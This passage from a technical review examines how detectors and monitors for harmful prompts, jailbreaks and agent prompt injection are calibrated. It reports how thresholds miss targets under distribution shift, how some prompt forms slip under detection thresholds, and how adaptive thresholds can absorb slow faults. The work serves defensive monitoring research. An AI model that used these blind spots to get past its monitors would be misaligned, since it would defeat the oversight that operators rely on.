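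Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether the small calibration set was the cause. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts stayed below the rate with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered rather than the number. They also removed WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak, in case some "safe" prompts were harmful, but the rates hardly changed.

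Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, distinguishes the same two causes and notes that more calibration data can fix only the first. To monitor an AI agent, Gao chose thresholds intended to give a 10 percent false-alarm rate, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7 to 20.0 percent. Formal bounds on the error rate don't help here, because they assume that the calibration cases resemble the cases met in use.

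Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that Dolly also supplied 300 of their 800 safe anchors. New Dolly prompts lie close to those anchors and get low scores, so a threshold set on them is too low for prompts from other sources. This overlap can't explain everything, since perplexity has no anchors and missed the target on all four models. A similar overlap may have lowered the false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues report on harmless prompts containing alarming words, which was only 2 percent. OR-Bench supplied both those test prompts and 200 of the safe anchors.

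### Errors in both directions

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly. A mismatch between calibration data and traffic can also make a threshold too strict. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, with a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of safe validation conversations. On test conversations from the same mix of sources, the probe flagged 5.4 percent of the safe ones. By source, the rate was 2.5 percent for synthetic conversations, 6.9 percent for those from deployment, and 9.6 and 19.3 percent for those from two outside suppliers, though the last figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56 percent. A company whose customers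 mostly write code could have chosen a lower threshold and detected more misuse while still flagging at most 5 percent of safe conversations.

An average false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates on individual sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested several wordings of the instruction for a language model that judges prompts. The wording with the highest detection rate, 93 percent, had a false-alarm rate of 18.9 percent overall but 91.1 percent on one set of harmless emails. To test their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on short harmless prompts unrelated to coding and measured false alarms on short harmless coding prompts, so their results include some of the error that comes from applying a threshold to a different kind of prompt.

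The most extreme failure came from a threshold set on synthetic safe data. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted GradSafe to conversations by scoring short stretches of the user's messages and keeping the highest score. They first set the threshold using 183 safe conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. It flagged more than 90 percent of 2,000 real WildChat conversations. Length explains some of this, because most of the synthetic conversations had only two user messages, and longer conversations have more stretches that could score high. The AUROC also fell from 0.98 to 0.76, which changing the threshold could not fix.

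### What the correction costs

When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. Because the new threshold was higher, the average detection rate over the twelve categories fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent on Llama-2 and from 93.3 to 74.2 percent on Llama-3. On Mistral, GradSafe's average fell from 75.4 to 35.0 percent, while HiddenDetect's rose from 3.7 to 9.4 percent because its Dolly threshold had been too high.

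On real traffic, the Dolly threshold's detection rate of 96.5 percent came with a false-alarm rate of 23.6 percent, rather than the intended 5 percent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and spread evenly over the categories. The Dolly threshold gives about 97 correct alerts and 2,300 false ones, and the ToxicChat threshold gives 57 correct alerts and about 530 false ones. Switching to the ToxicChat threshold raises precision from 4 to 10 percent but also raises misses from about 3 to 43. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss does, but only the ToxicChat threshold gives the false-alarm rate that the operator asked for.

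A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is a more realistic target for a busy service, and the detectors were much weaker there. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 was 12.5 percent. None of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6 percent on any model, although their average AUROCs reached 0.962. Other probes can do better at this false-alarm rate. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, and it detected 80 percent of the harmful conversations in their test data. That test covered only cyber misuse, and its conversations came from the same sources as the training data.

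### The detection cliff

Detection rates varied widely between categories, which the averages do not show. With the ToxicChat threshold on Llama-2, MTK detected 96 percent of one category and 3 percent of another. The table gives results on the four models for one category, which Tehabsim and colleagues label SAA.

| Model | AUROC | Detection at a 1% target | Detection at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
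| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

On Llama-2, the initial threshold detected 57 of 500 harmful prompts (11.4 percent) and falsely flagged 27 of 500 safe ones (5.4 percent). Lowering the threshold raised detections to all 500 and false alarms to 38 (7.6 percent). The scores of 443 harmful prompts and 11 safe ones lay in the narrow band between the two thresholds.

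If the safe and harmful scores were instead distributed smoothly, as two Gaussians with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.942, detection would be about 73 percent at the first threshold and 79 percent at the second.

A cluster of harmful prompts with similar scores explains the whole table fairly well. The AUROC is the average share of safe prompts that score below a harmful one. If every harmful prompt had the same score, the share of safe prompts above that score would be one minus the AUROC, and detection would jump from 0 to 100 percent when the false-alarm rate passed that share. For Llama-2 the jump would come at 5.8 percent, between the two thresholds. For Mistral it would come at 1.9 percent, so a 5 percent target would detect every harmful prompt and a 1 percent target would detect none. For Llama-3 and Vicuna it would come at about 8 and 15 percent, so neither target would detect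 any.

The scores might cluster because all the released SAA prompts make the same request. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues wrote 850 different requests in the SAA form. MTK detected 11.2 percent of them on Llama-2 and 0.7 percent on Llama-3, about the same as for the released prompts. When they made the same requests without the SAA form, detection rose to 93.5 and 96.9 percent. The form of the prompts, more than their subject, keeps them below the threshold on these two models.

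When a small change in the threshold causes a large change in detection, the detection rate depends partly on which calibration prompts were drawn. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the realised rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a different draw could plausibly have raised detection on Llama-2 well above 11 percent. The failure on Llama-3 is less sensitive to the draw because the cluster lies further below the threshold.

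Low detection despite a good AUROC was common in the study. At the 5 percent target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable category with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and detection below 20 percent. Nine still did when SAA was left out. Gao found a more extreme example in agent monitoring, where one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 harmful cases at its 5 percent threshold.

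In other combinations, the scores ranked the prompts wrongly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so most safe prompts scored above the harmful ones and no reasonable threshold would have helped. Perplexity, the weakest method on average, detected every SAA prompt on three of the models at the 1 percent target. Tehabsim and colleagues suggest using perplexity to complement the internal detectors, not replace them.

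### Changing the reference set

Zhang and colleagues had tested MTK's reference set themselves and reported "strong detection performance across all anchor configurations". On Llama-2, the average AUROC was 0.838 with 200 anchors of each kind, 0.938 with 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. Across several sources of anchors, it was 0.880 ± 0.034. These changes are moderate, but a category whose scores cluster near the detection threshold can go from undetected to fully detected with almost no change in AUROC.

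Tehabsim and colleagues first reran MTK with 50 random seeds. Average AUROC changed little, but detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 30 percent. The seed in MTK's code sets the anchors, the test prompts and the isolation forest's random choices, so this run could not show which one caused the variation. Tehabsim and colleagues then redrew only the anchors, keeping the test prompts and the forest's random choices fixed, and detection still ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

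The variation between reference sets did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from the limited sample of prompts. The redraws are therefore good evidence that the choice of anchors can change detection, but weak evidence that it matters more than other sources of variation.

The seeds in the released code were also favourable, ranking first of 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. A user who draws new anchors should therefore expect somewhat worse results than the released configuration gives. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds.

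A more controlled test replaced 200 of the 800 harmful anchors. In one version, the new anchors were ordinary harmful prompts from the same source as the old ones. In another, they resembled SAA prompts but were not test prompts. The threshold was reset each time for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average for the other eleven categories, over three reference sets.

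| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 61% | 0.2 / 79% | 44 / 47% | 1 / 56% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0 / 56% | 0.2 / 79% | 36 / 42% | 1 / 56% |
| Prompts resembling SAA | 71 / 56% | 100 / 73% | 32 / 10% | 100 / 49% |

On three models, the tailored anchors raised SAA detection from almost nothing to between 71 and 100 percent, while the ordinary ones did not. This is strong evidence that the content of the reference set caused the gain. With the tailored anchors, average detection of the other categories fell by 6 or 7 points on Llama-3 and Vicuna. On Llama-2 that average fell just as much with ordinary anchors, so the tailored ones probably did not cause the drop. Mistral did worse on both SAA and the other categories, and its detection of the other categories fell to 10 percent. A team that added examples of a newly discovered category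 and retested only that category would not notice such a loss.

MTK's formula helps explain why tailored anchors work. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts originally had fewer harmful anchors near them than safe prompts did. Adding anchors that resemble SAA prompts presumably makes harmful anchors their nearest neighbours, which raises r and makes their pattern unusual in a way the isolation forest can detect.

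Three faulty anchors among the 1,600 entries in the Llama-2 reference set made the detector look better at ranking SAA prompts than it would have with clean data. The three were harmful anchors with formatting errors, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, reference sets with more of these faulty anchors gave a higher AUROC for SAA (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary anchors had much less effect. The faulty anchors did not account for the low detection at the 5 percent target.

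### A guardrail based on text similarity

Detectors that don't use a model's internal states have the same problem with calibration data. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for AI agents that message one another. DonkeyRail flags a reply whose wording closely matches the records the agent retrieved, because a harmful instruction hidden in a record may reappear in the reply and reach the next agent. Legitimate replies can also match those records, as when a user asks for a quotation.

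Xiao collected 192 safe replies for calibration and 192 for testing from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. A quarter of the replies were ordinary acknowledgments, and the rest quoted, paraphrased or reused a record at the user's request. The test replies came from new request templates and record formats. Before collecting data, Xiao decided to set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three false alarms among the calibration replies.

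| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, calibration replies | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| False alarms, test replies | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |
| False alarms, test replies, default threshold | 70 of 192 (36.5%) | 98 of 192 (51.0%) |
| Harmful replies detected | 1 of 19 | none occurred |
| Harmful replies detected, default threshold | 11 of 19 | none occurred |

The zeros in the first row were a warning. The rule allowed up to three alarms, so getting none means that the four highest calibration scores were identical. The threshold was immediately above the score these safe replies shared, so a slight increase in similarity was enough to turn others like them into false alarms.

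The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 templates, so zero alarms among them was weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than 192 independent replies would have given. In an earlier experiment, the calibration and test replies shared templates and differed only in the individual records. The calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on those test replies, but it also missed all 13 harmful ones. The main experiment changed templates and record formats together, so its results don't show which change caused the false alarms. The rates also depend on Xiao's mix of tasks, half of which called for copying, so they don't estimate how often the guardrail would misfire on real email.

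Better calibration data would not have fixed DonkeyRail. Xiao counted a reply as harmful only if the next two agents both acted on the planted instruction. DonkeyRail separated Luna's harmful replies from its safe test replies with an AUROC of 0.64. At the default threshold, it flagged all 123 test replies in which either model correctly reproduced a full record at the user's request. A threshold high enough to let such replies through will also miss most harmful replies, because many harmful replies share less wording with the records than a legitimate quotation does.

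## Calibrating alarms that run continuously

A guardrail that checks a single prompt computes one score and makes one decision. A monitor that follows a conversation or a robot computes a new score at every step, and each score is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent per reading and the readings are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n readings is

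1 − 0.99^n.

If each reading of a safe conversation has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent over 10 readings, 63 percent over 100 and over 99 percent over 500. Almost every long, safe conversation would trigger an alarm, even though the threshold meets its 1 percent target for each reading.

Successive readings are rarely independent, so, as Gao points out, the false-alarm rate per reading only sets limits on the rate per episode. If each episode has 100 readings and 1 percent of all readings are false alarms, the share of episodes with a false alarm can range from 1 percent to 100 percent. It is 1 percent if the false alarms all fall in the same few episodes, at every reading, and 100 percent if each episode has exactly one. An operator can't determine which case applies by collecting more data on single readings.

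### One score per episode

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target by the number of readings. A target of 1 percent over 100 readings becomes 0.01 percent per reading, and the episode rate then stays at or below 1 percent however the readings depend on each other. But the correction is too strict when neighbouring readings are similar. It also needs a lot of data, because the corrected quantile rule requires at least 9,999 safe episodes to set a threshold for 0.01 percent.

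The usual alternative is to record the highest score in each safe episode and apply the quantile rule to these maxima. A safe episode triggers a false alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the false-alarm rate for maxima equals the rate per episode. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes both options for image generators that may be copying a training image.

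Statisticians call a threshold conformal if its error rate follows from the rank of a new score among the calibration scores. This requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration episodes and the new one is equally probable. Independent episodes from one source meet this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes for a robot monitor that the readings within an episode don't have to be exchangeable, which makes the method suitable for video. The same paper warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator can make the episodes no longer exchangeable.

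Using maxima has two drawbacks. A thousand conversations with 100 readings each provide only 1,000 calibration cases. The maximum also tends to grow with the length of the episode, so a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent over 100 independent readings gives 4.9 percent over 500.

A constant threshold also ignores any normal rise or fall of the scores during an episode. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes how SAFE, a monitor for robot policies, uses a threshold that changes over time. The average score curve of successful runs sets the threshold's shape, the spread around that curve sets its width at each step, and a conformal quantile sets its overall height. This should help when runs proceed at a similar pace, but less when one run takes twice as long as another.

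### One threshold or a sequential test

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a single calibrated threshold with more elaborate statistical tests. The monitors receive a score after every step of a language model's output (a step may be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply). The score is usually another model's estimate of the probability that the output is safe. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold, so whether it raises one depends on the lowest score in the sequence instead of the maximum.

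They set the threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control takes n safe sequences, counts the number k that would raise an alarm at each candidate threshold, and selects the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target rate.

This is the corrected quantile rule again, and its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. The second way is to compute an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and select the highest threshold whose bound meets the target. This guarantee holds for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5 percent, though it requires a stricter threshold.

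The more elaborate method, called e-valuator, accumulates evidence over time. After each step it computes

M = (probability of the scores so far if the output is unsafe) / (their probability if it is safe).

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the target rate. For a target of 5 percent, the threshold is 20. Suppose each new score is three times as probable in an unsafe sequence as in a safe one, regardless of the earlier scores. M then triples at each step, from 3 to 9 to 27, and the alarm comes at the third step.

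For safe sequences, M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for any number of steps, so the method needs no correction for repeated readings. However, the true probabilities are unknown, so e-valuator has to train a classifier for every step to estimate them.

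A second version of e-valuator replaces the fixed limit of 1/α with a threshold set from the highest M in each of a set of held-out safe sequences. Like the simple monitor, it uses the maximum from each episode, but of the accumulated evidence instead of the raw score.

| Method | Quantity compared with the threshold | Guarantee on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Raw score | On average over calibration sets |
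| Upper confidence bound | Raw score | For most calibration sets, at a chosen confidence |
| E-valuator, anytime version | Accumulated evidence | At any length, if the estimated probabilities are correct |
| E-valuator, calibrated version | Accumulated evidence | For most calibration sets, at a chosen confidence |

The first test used solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B wrote for mathematics problems. Haiku solved 90 percent of the problems and Mistral solved 26 percent. A model trained to grade reasoning steps supplied the scores. The second test used two collections of harmful output. One contained conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, scored by Llama Guard. The other, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, scored by a small model fine-tuned on FineHarm.

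The simple monitors met their guarantees in every test. Only the anytime version of e-valuator violated its guarantee, exceeding its targets of 5 and 10 percent on Mistral's solutions. Errors in the estimated probabilities are a likely cause. The calibrated version of e-valuator and the upper confidence bound detected similar shares of wrong solutions, while conformal risk control detected more than the upper bound. The single thresholds detected the most harmful output on FineHarm, and the calibrated e-valuator detected the most in the testers' conversations. Overall, a single threshold performed about as well as the more complex method and is much easier to build.

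Schirmer and colleagues also found that the single thresholds raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution. This evidence is weaker, because they averaged each monitor's delay only over the sequences it detected. A monitor that also catches hard cases late gets a longer average delay, even if it is just as quick on the easy ones. Comparing delays on sequences that all the monitors detected would remove this problem.

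The choice of score mattered more than the choice of statistical method. At a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, monitors that used the grading model detected over 90 percent of Mistral's wrong solutions. Monitors that used Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, detected about half. With Llama Guard's scores, detection never exceeded 80 percent on the testers' conversations. The comparison of scores covered false-alarm targets from 5 to 50 percent, so it doesn't show how the monitors would perform at the 1 percent a busy service might need.

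Unlike E-valuator, risk control can also guarantee a limit on the miss rate. The designer uses labelled unsafe sequences to select the lowest threshold that keeps the miss rate within a target, and accepts the resulting false-alarm rate.

### What a guarantee costs

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simple bound on the sampling error of a calibrated threshold. For n independent cases, the probability that the observed and true shares of scores above a threshold differ by more than ε, at any threshold at all, is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

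ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 calibration cases and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. If 1 percent of the calibration cases lie above the threshold, the designer can guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 + 4.3 = 5.3 percent. At 10,000 readings or episodes a day, that limit allows up to 530 false alarms a day, compared with the nominal 100.

The order-statistic bound is much tighter because it covers only one threshold, whose rank the designer fixed in advance. If r − 1 of m independent calibration scores exceed the threshold, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, which also describes the sampling error of the quantile rule. The guaranteed rate is the 95th percentile of this distribution. With ten of 1,000 cases above the threshold, r is 11 and the guaranteed rate is 1.7 percent.

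| Calibration cases | Cases above the threshold | Guaranteed rate, Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | Guaranteed rate, order statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.05% |

The first bound is loose because it uses the same margin at every threshold, and that margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. With 1,000 cases, the observed share above the median has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for the share above the top 1 percent. But the bound remains valid even if the designer chooses the threshold after looking at the calibration scores.

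Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 cases and the order-statistic bound, only four cases may lie above the threshold instead of ten. The expected false-alarm rate is then 5/1,001, or 0.5 percent, which is half of what is allowed, and the alarm misses the detections that a looser threshold would have caught. With the first bound, 1,000 cases can't guarantee 1 percent at any threshold, because the margin alone is 4.3 percentage points.

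Even the tighter bound needs a minimum amount of data. If the threshold equals the highest of m calibration scores, the guarantee holds only when

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95 percent confidence, this takes 59 safe cases for a 5 percent rate, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The cases must be independent, so for a continuous alarm each case must be a separate episode. Exchangeability is enough only for a guarantee that holds on average.

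### Guaranteed thresholds for agent monitors

Gao applied the order-statistic bound to monitors for language models and agents on four tasks: recognising high-stakes user messages, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output, and predicting whether a web agent would fail its task. The table shows monitors that combine a model's activations with features of the visible text.

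| Task | Safe calibration cases | False alarms / detection, 5% target | False alarms / detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| Web-agent failures | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate with little data requires a conservative threshold. In the first row, with 69 safe cases, a 5 percent guarantee puts the threshold at the highest calibration score, where the expected false-alarm rate is only 1/70, or 1.4 percent. The last row has 23 cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10 percent guarantee, so Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor has no false alarms because it never raises an alarm.

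Gao also measured how much the safety margin reduces detection of refusals. With activations alone, the guaranteed 10 percent threshold detected 77.8 percent of refusals with 8.7 percent false alarms. An ordinary 10 percent threshold detected 81.3 percent, but its false alarm rate was 11.4 percent, above the target.

The third row shows the missed 10 percent target mentioned earlier. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a false-alarm rate of 18.7 percent or more would have had only a 0.17 percent chance of occurring, so the tasks must have differed. The guarantee also holds only on average across kinds of task. At the 5 percent target, a monitor that read only the text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent overall but 14.3 percent on tasks that used the messaging tool Slack.

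The rates for hidden instructions also depend on what counts as a case. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case, since each attempt gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. An agent that makes only one attempt would need a separately calibrated monitor.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Fixed thresholds lose their guarantee when the scores of safe cases drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed updating the threshold after every outcome. They predicted a range for the next day's volatility of a stock, checked whether the actual value fell inside it, and adjusted the error level used to compute the next range:

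next level = current level + η · (target − error).

The error is 1 if the value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. An error of 1 lowers the level, which widens the next range. The adaptation rate η, a new hyperparameter, controls the size of each adjustment.

Over a long period, the average error rate approaches the target even if the data change in arbitrary ways. With a starting target of 10 percent, the average after T steps differs from the target by at most (0.9 + η)/(Tη). This bound falls to 1 percentage point after 18,100 steps with η = 0.005, and after 1,900 steps with η = 0.05.

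A large η improves the bound but makes the level unstable. At η = 0.05, each error lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points, so three errors in a row take it from 10 percent to below zero, where the method accepts every possible value. A run of successes then raises it again. The average error rate can be on target while the method alternates between ranges that are too wide to be useful and too narrow. In *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a related method that scales its updates by the recent spread of scores produced extremely wide ranges and lost its guarantee at a rate of 1. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) varied the rate from a tenth to ten times its default when labelling cell types. Most classes were stable, but one stayed above its error target for longer at the high rates.

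If η is too small, the method behaves almost like a fixed threshold and makes too many errors after a shift. Gibbs and Candès show that the value minimising their error bound is proportional to the square root of the shift per step, so that value doubles when the data drift four times as fast. The speed of future drift is unknown, so η can't be set this way in practice. They chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels on their stock data and still adapted to shifts.

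Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used the same value in a collision monitor for simulated cars. The monitor predicts the car's smallest clearance from any obstacle over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is below a margin based on past prediction errors. It updates the margin five steps later, when the true clearance is known. The third result column adds predictors fine-tuned on situations with large errors.

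| Situation | Detection / precision, fixed | Detection / precision, adaptive | Detection / precision, adaptive and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, normal sensors | 66 / 68% | 90 / 56% | Not tested |
| Small car, five laser rays missing | 56 / 85% | 56 / 92% | 94 / 76% |
| Small car, noisy laser | 90 / 79% | 96 / 61% | 98 / 79% |
| Race car, normal traffic | 96 / 74% | 96 / 75% | Not tested |
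| Race car, heavier traffic | 90 / 67% | 97 / 54% | 98 / 59% |

Adaptation raised detection in three of the five situations but lowered precision in all three. With five rays missing, adaptation didn't improve detection, but fine-tuning the predictor did. The adaptive version also recomputed its margin from the current run's errors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation rate. The small car's runs lasted at most 200 steps, which is short for a long-run guarantee. After 185 steps at this rate, the theory guarantees only that the margin was large enough at least 79 percent of the time, although the target was 90 percent.

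Most guardrails don't learn soon afterwards which alarms were correct. They can still adapt by keeping the share of readings that raise an alarm constant. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a monitor that updates its threshold q by

next q = q + η · (alarm − α),

where alarm is 1 or 0 and η is now in units of the score. With α = 1 percent and η = 0.1, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.001. The alarm rate returns to 1 percent after any lasting shift, whether the cause is harmless or dangerous.

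Atarmla calculates how many alarms a fault can trigger before the threshold adapts to it. If a fault permanently raises every score by δ, the monitor raises about δ/η extra alarms in total. For a rise of 2 and η = 0.1, that is 20 extra alarms, after which the rate returns to 1 percent even if the fault continues. If a fault raises the scores by c per step, the alarm rate becomes α + c/η as long as the threshold can rise as fast as the scores. With the same η and c = 0.0005, the rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, however far the scores have moved.

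Lowering η to 0.01 would give 200 extra alarms for the sudden fault and an alarm rate of 6 percent for the slow one, but harmless drift of the same size would cause just as many false alarms. Atarmla proves that no method that uses only the scores can avoid this conflict. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-alarm rate at 1 percent under any harmless drift of up to v per step. If a fault raises the scores by 2v per step while harmless drift lowers them by v, the scores rise by v per step, exactly as they would under harmless upward drift alone. The monitor can therefore detect the fault at most 1 percent of the time.

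A method can also keep its error rate on target by giving less useful answers. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested an adaptive method that answers ten-option questions with a set of possible answers. After a harmful shift in computer-science questions, the correct answer was missing from 10.2 percent of the sets, close to the 10 percent target, but the sets contained 8.5 of the ten options on average. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose to 23.6 percent, and a separate alarm detected the change. An operator who uses an adaptive threshold therefore still needs a second check to detect problems.

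### Detecting a shift in the scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested such a check on four classifiers of harmful prompts: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and the smaller DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The check compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two samples that lie below the threshold. If 60 percent of the reference scores but only 35 percent of the recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.25.

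The window moves forward one prompt at a time, so this check also has the repeated-reading problem. Leong ran it on 50 streams of safe prompts, recorded the highest statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent per stream. The actual rates on 500-prompt control streams were 2.0 percent for Text-Moderation, 3.0 for Llama Guard, 8.0 for ShieldGemma and 9.5 for DeBERTa. Only one or two of the 50 maxima lie above the threshold, so sampling error may explain much of this spread. The calibration and control streams also shared prompts. A busy service would receive 500 prompts very quickly.

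Each test stream in the main test had 500 safe prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. All 800 streams eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted 694 (86.8 percent) as valid detections and excluded the rest because the alarm came before the change or the matching control stream also raised one. The average delay was 40 prompts with a window of 100 and 46 with a window of 200. The delay also depended on the classifier, with paraphrased requests taking 28 prompts to detect using DeBERTa's scores and 86 using ShieldGemma's.

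These conditions are easy because the traffic changed suddenly from safe to mostly harmful prompts. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, that part had to be 20 percent before the check detected at least 80 percent of the shifts, and detection took 365 prompts. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, achieved this when only 4 percent of the traffic changed, but took 931 prompts. Both results show only that the classifier's scores had changed, which does not necessarily mean it had become less accurate.

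Ordinary variety in the traffic can cause false alarms too. When Leong ran DeBERTa on a mixture of safe prompts that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov check rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6 percent. Two runs of CUSUM on such traffic had false-alarm rates of about 7 and 100 percent, so its advantage in the simulation may not carry over.

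After an alarm, Leong tried to restore the classifiers' error guarantee without new labels. The method weights each calibration prompt by the ratio of such prompts' frequency in the new traffic to their frequency in the old, then uses these weights to recompute the conformal threshold. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression on the classifier's internal representations and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage, the share of prompts whose true label is among those the method accepts. The target was 90 percent.

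| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases, unweighted → weighted | Jailbreaks, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5 → 78.5% | 82.5 → 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5 → 37% | 79 → 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5 → 19% | 54 → 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19 → 19.5% | 69 → 76.5% |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa but did little for the other three. Their representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough that the regression could perfectly separate the calibration prompts from the new traffic. Every calibration prompt was therefore scored as untypical of the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the calibration almost unchanged, and the method gives no error when this happens.

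Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before the regression raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, the method failed again for ShieldGemma, so the number of dimensions also needs testing. Leong didn't measure how often the method accepted both labels. Accepting both counts as correct coverage but leaves the decision to someone else. The calibration set also contained only safe prompts, while the shifted traffic contained only harmful ones. Reweighting assumes that the relation between prompts and labels stays the same, and no choice of weights can make a set of safe prompts represent harmful ones. The experiment therefore shows how the method can fail unnoticed, but it is a poor test of reweighting under more gradual changes in ordinary traffic.
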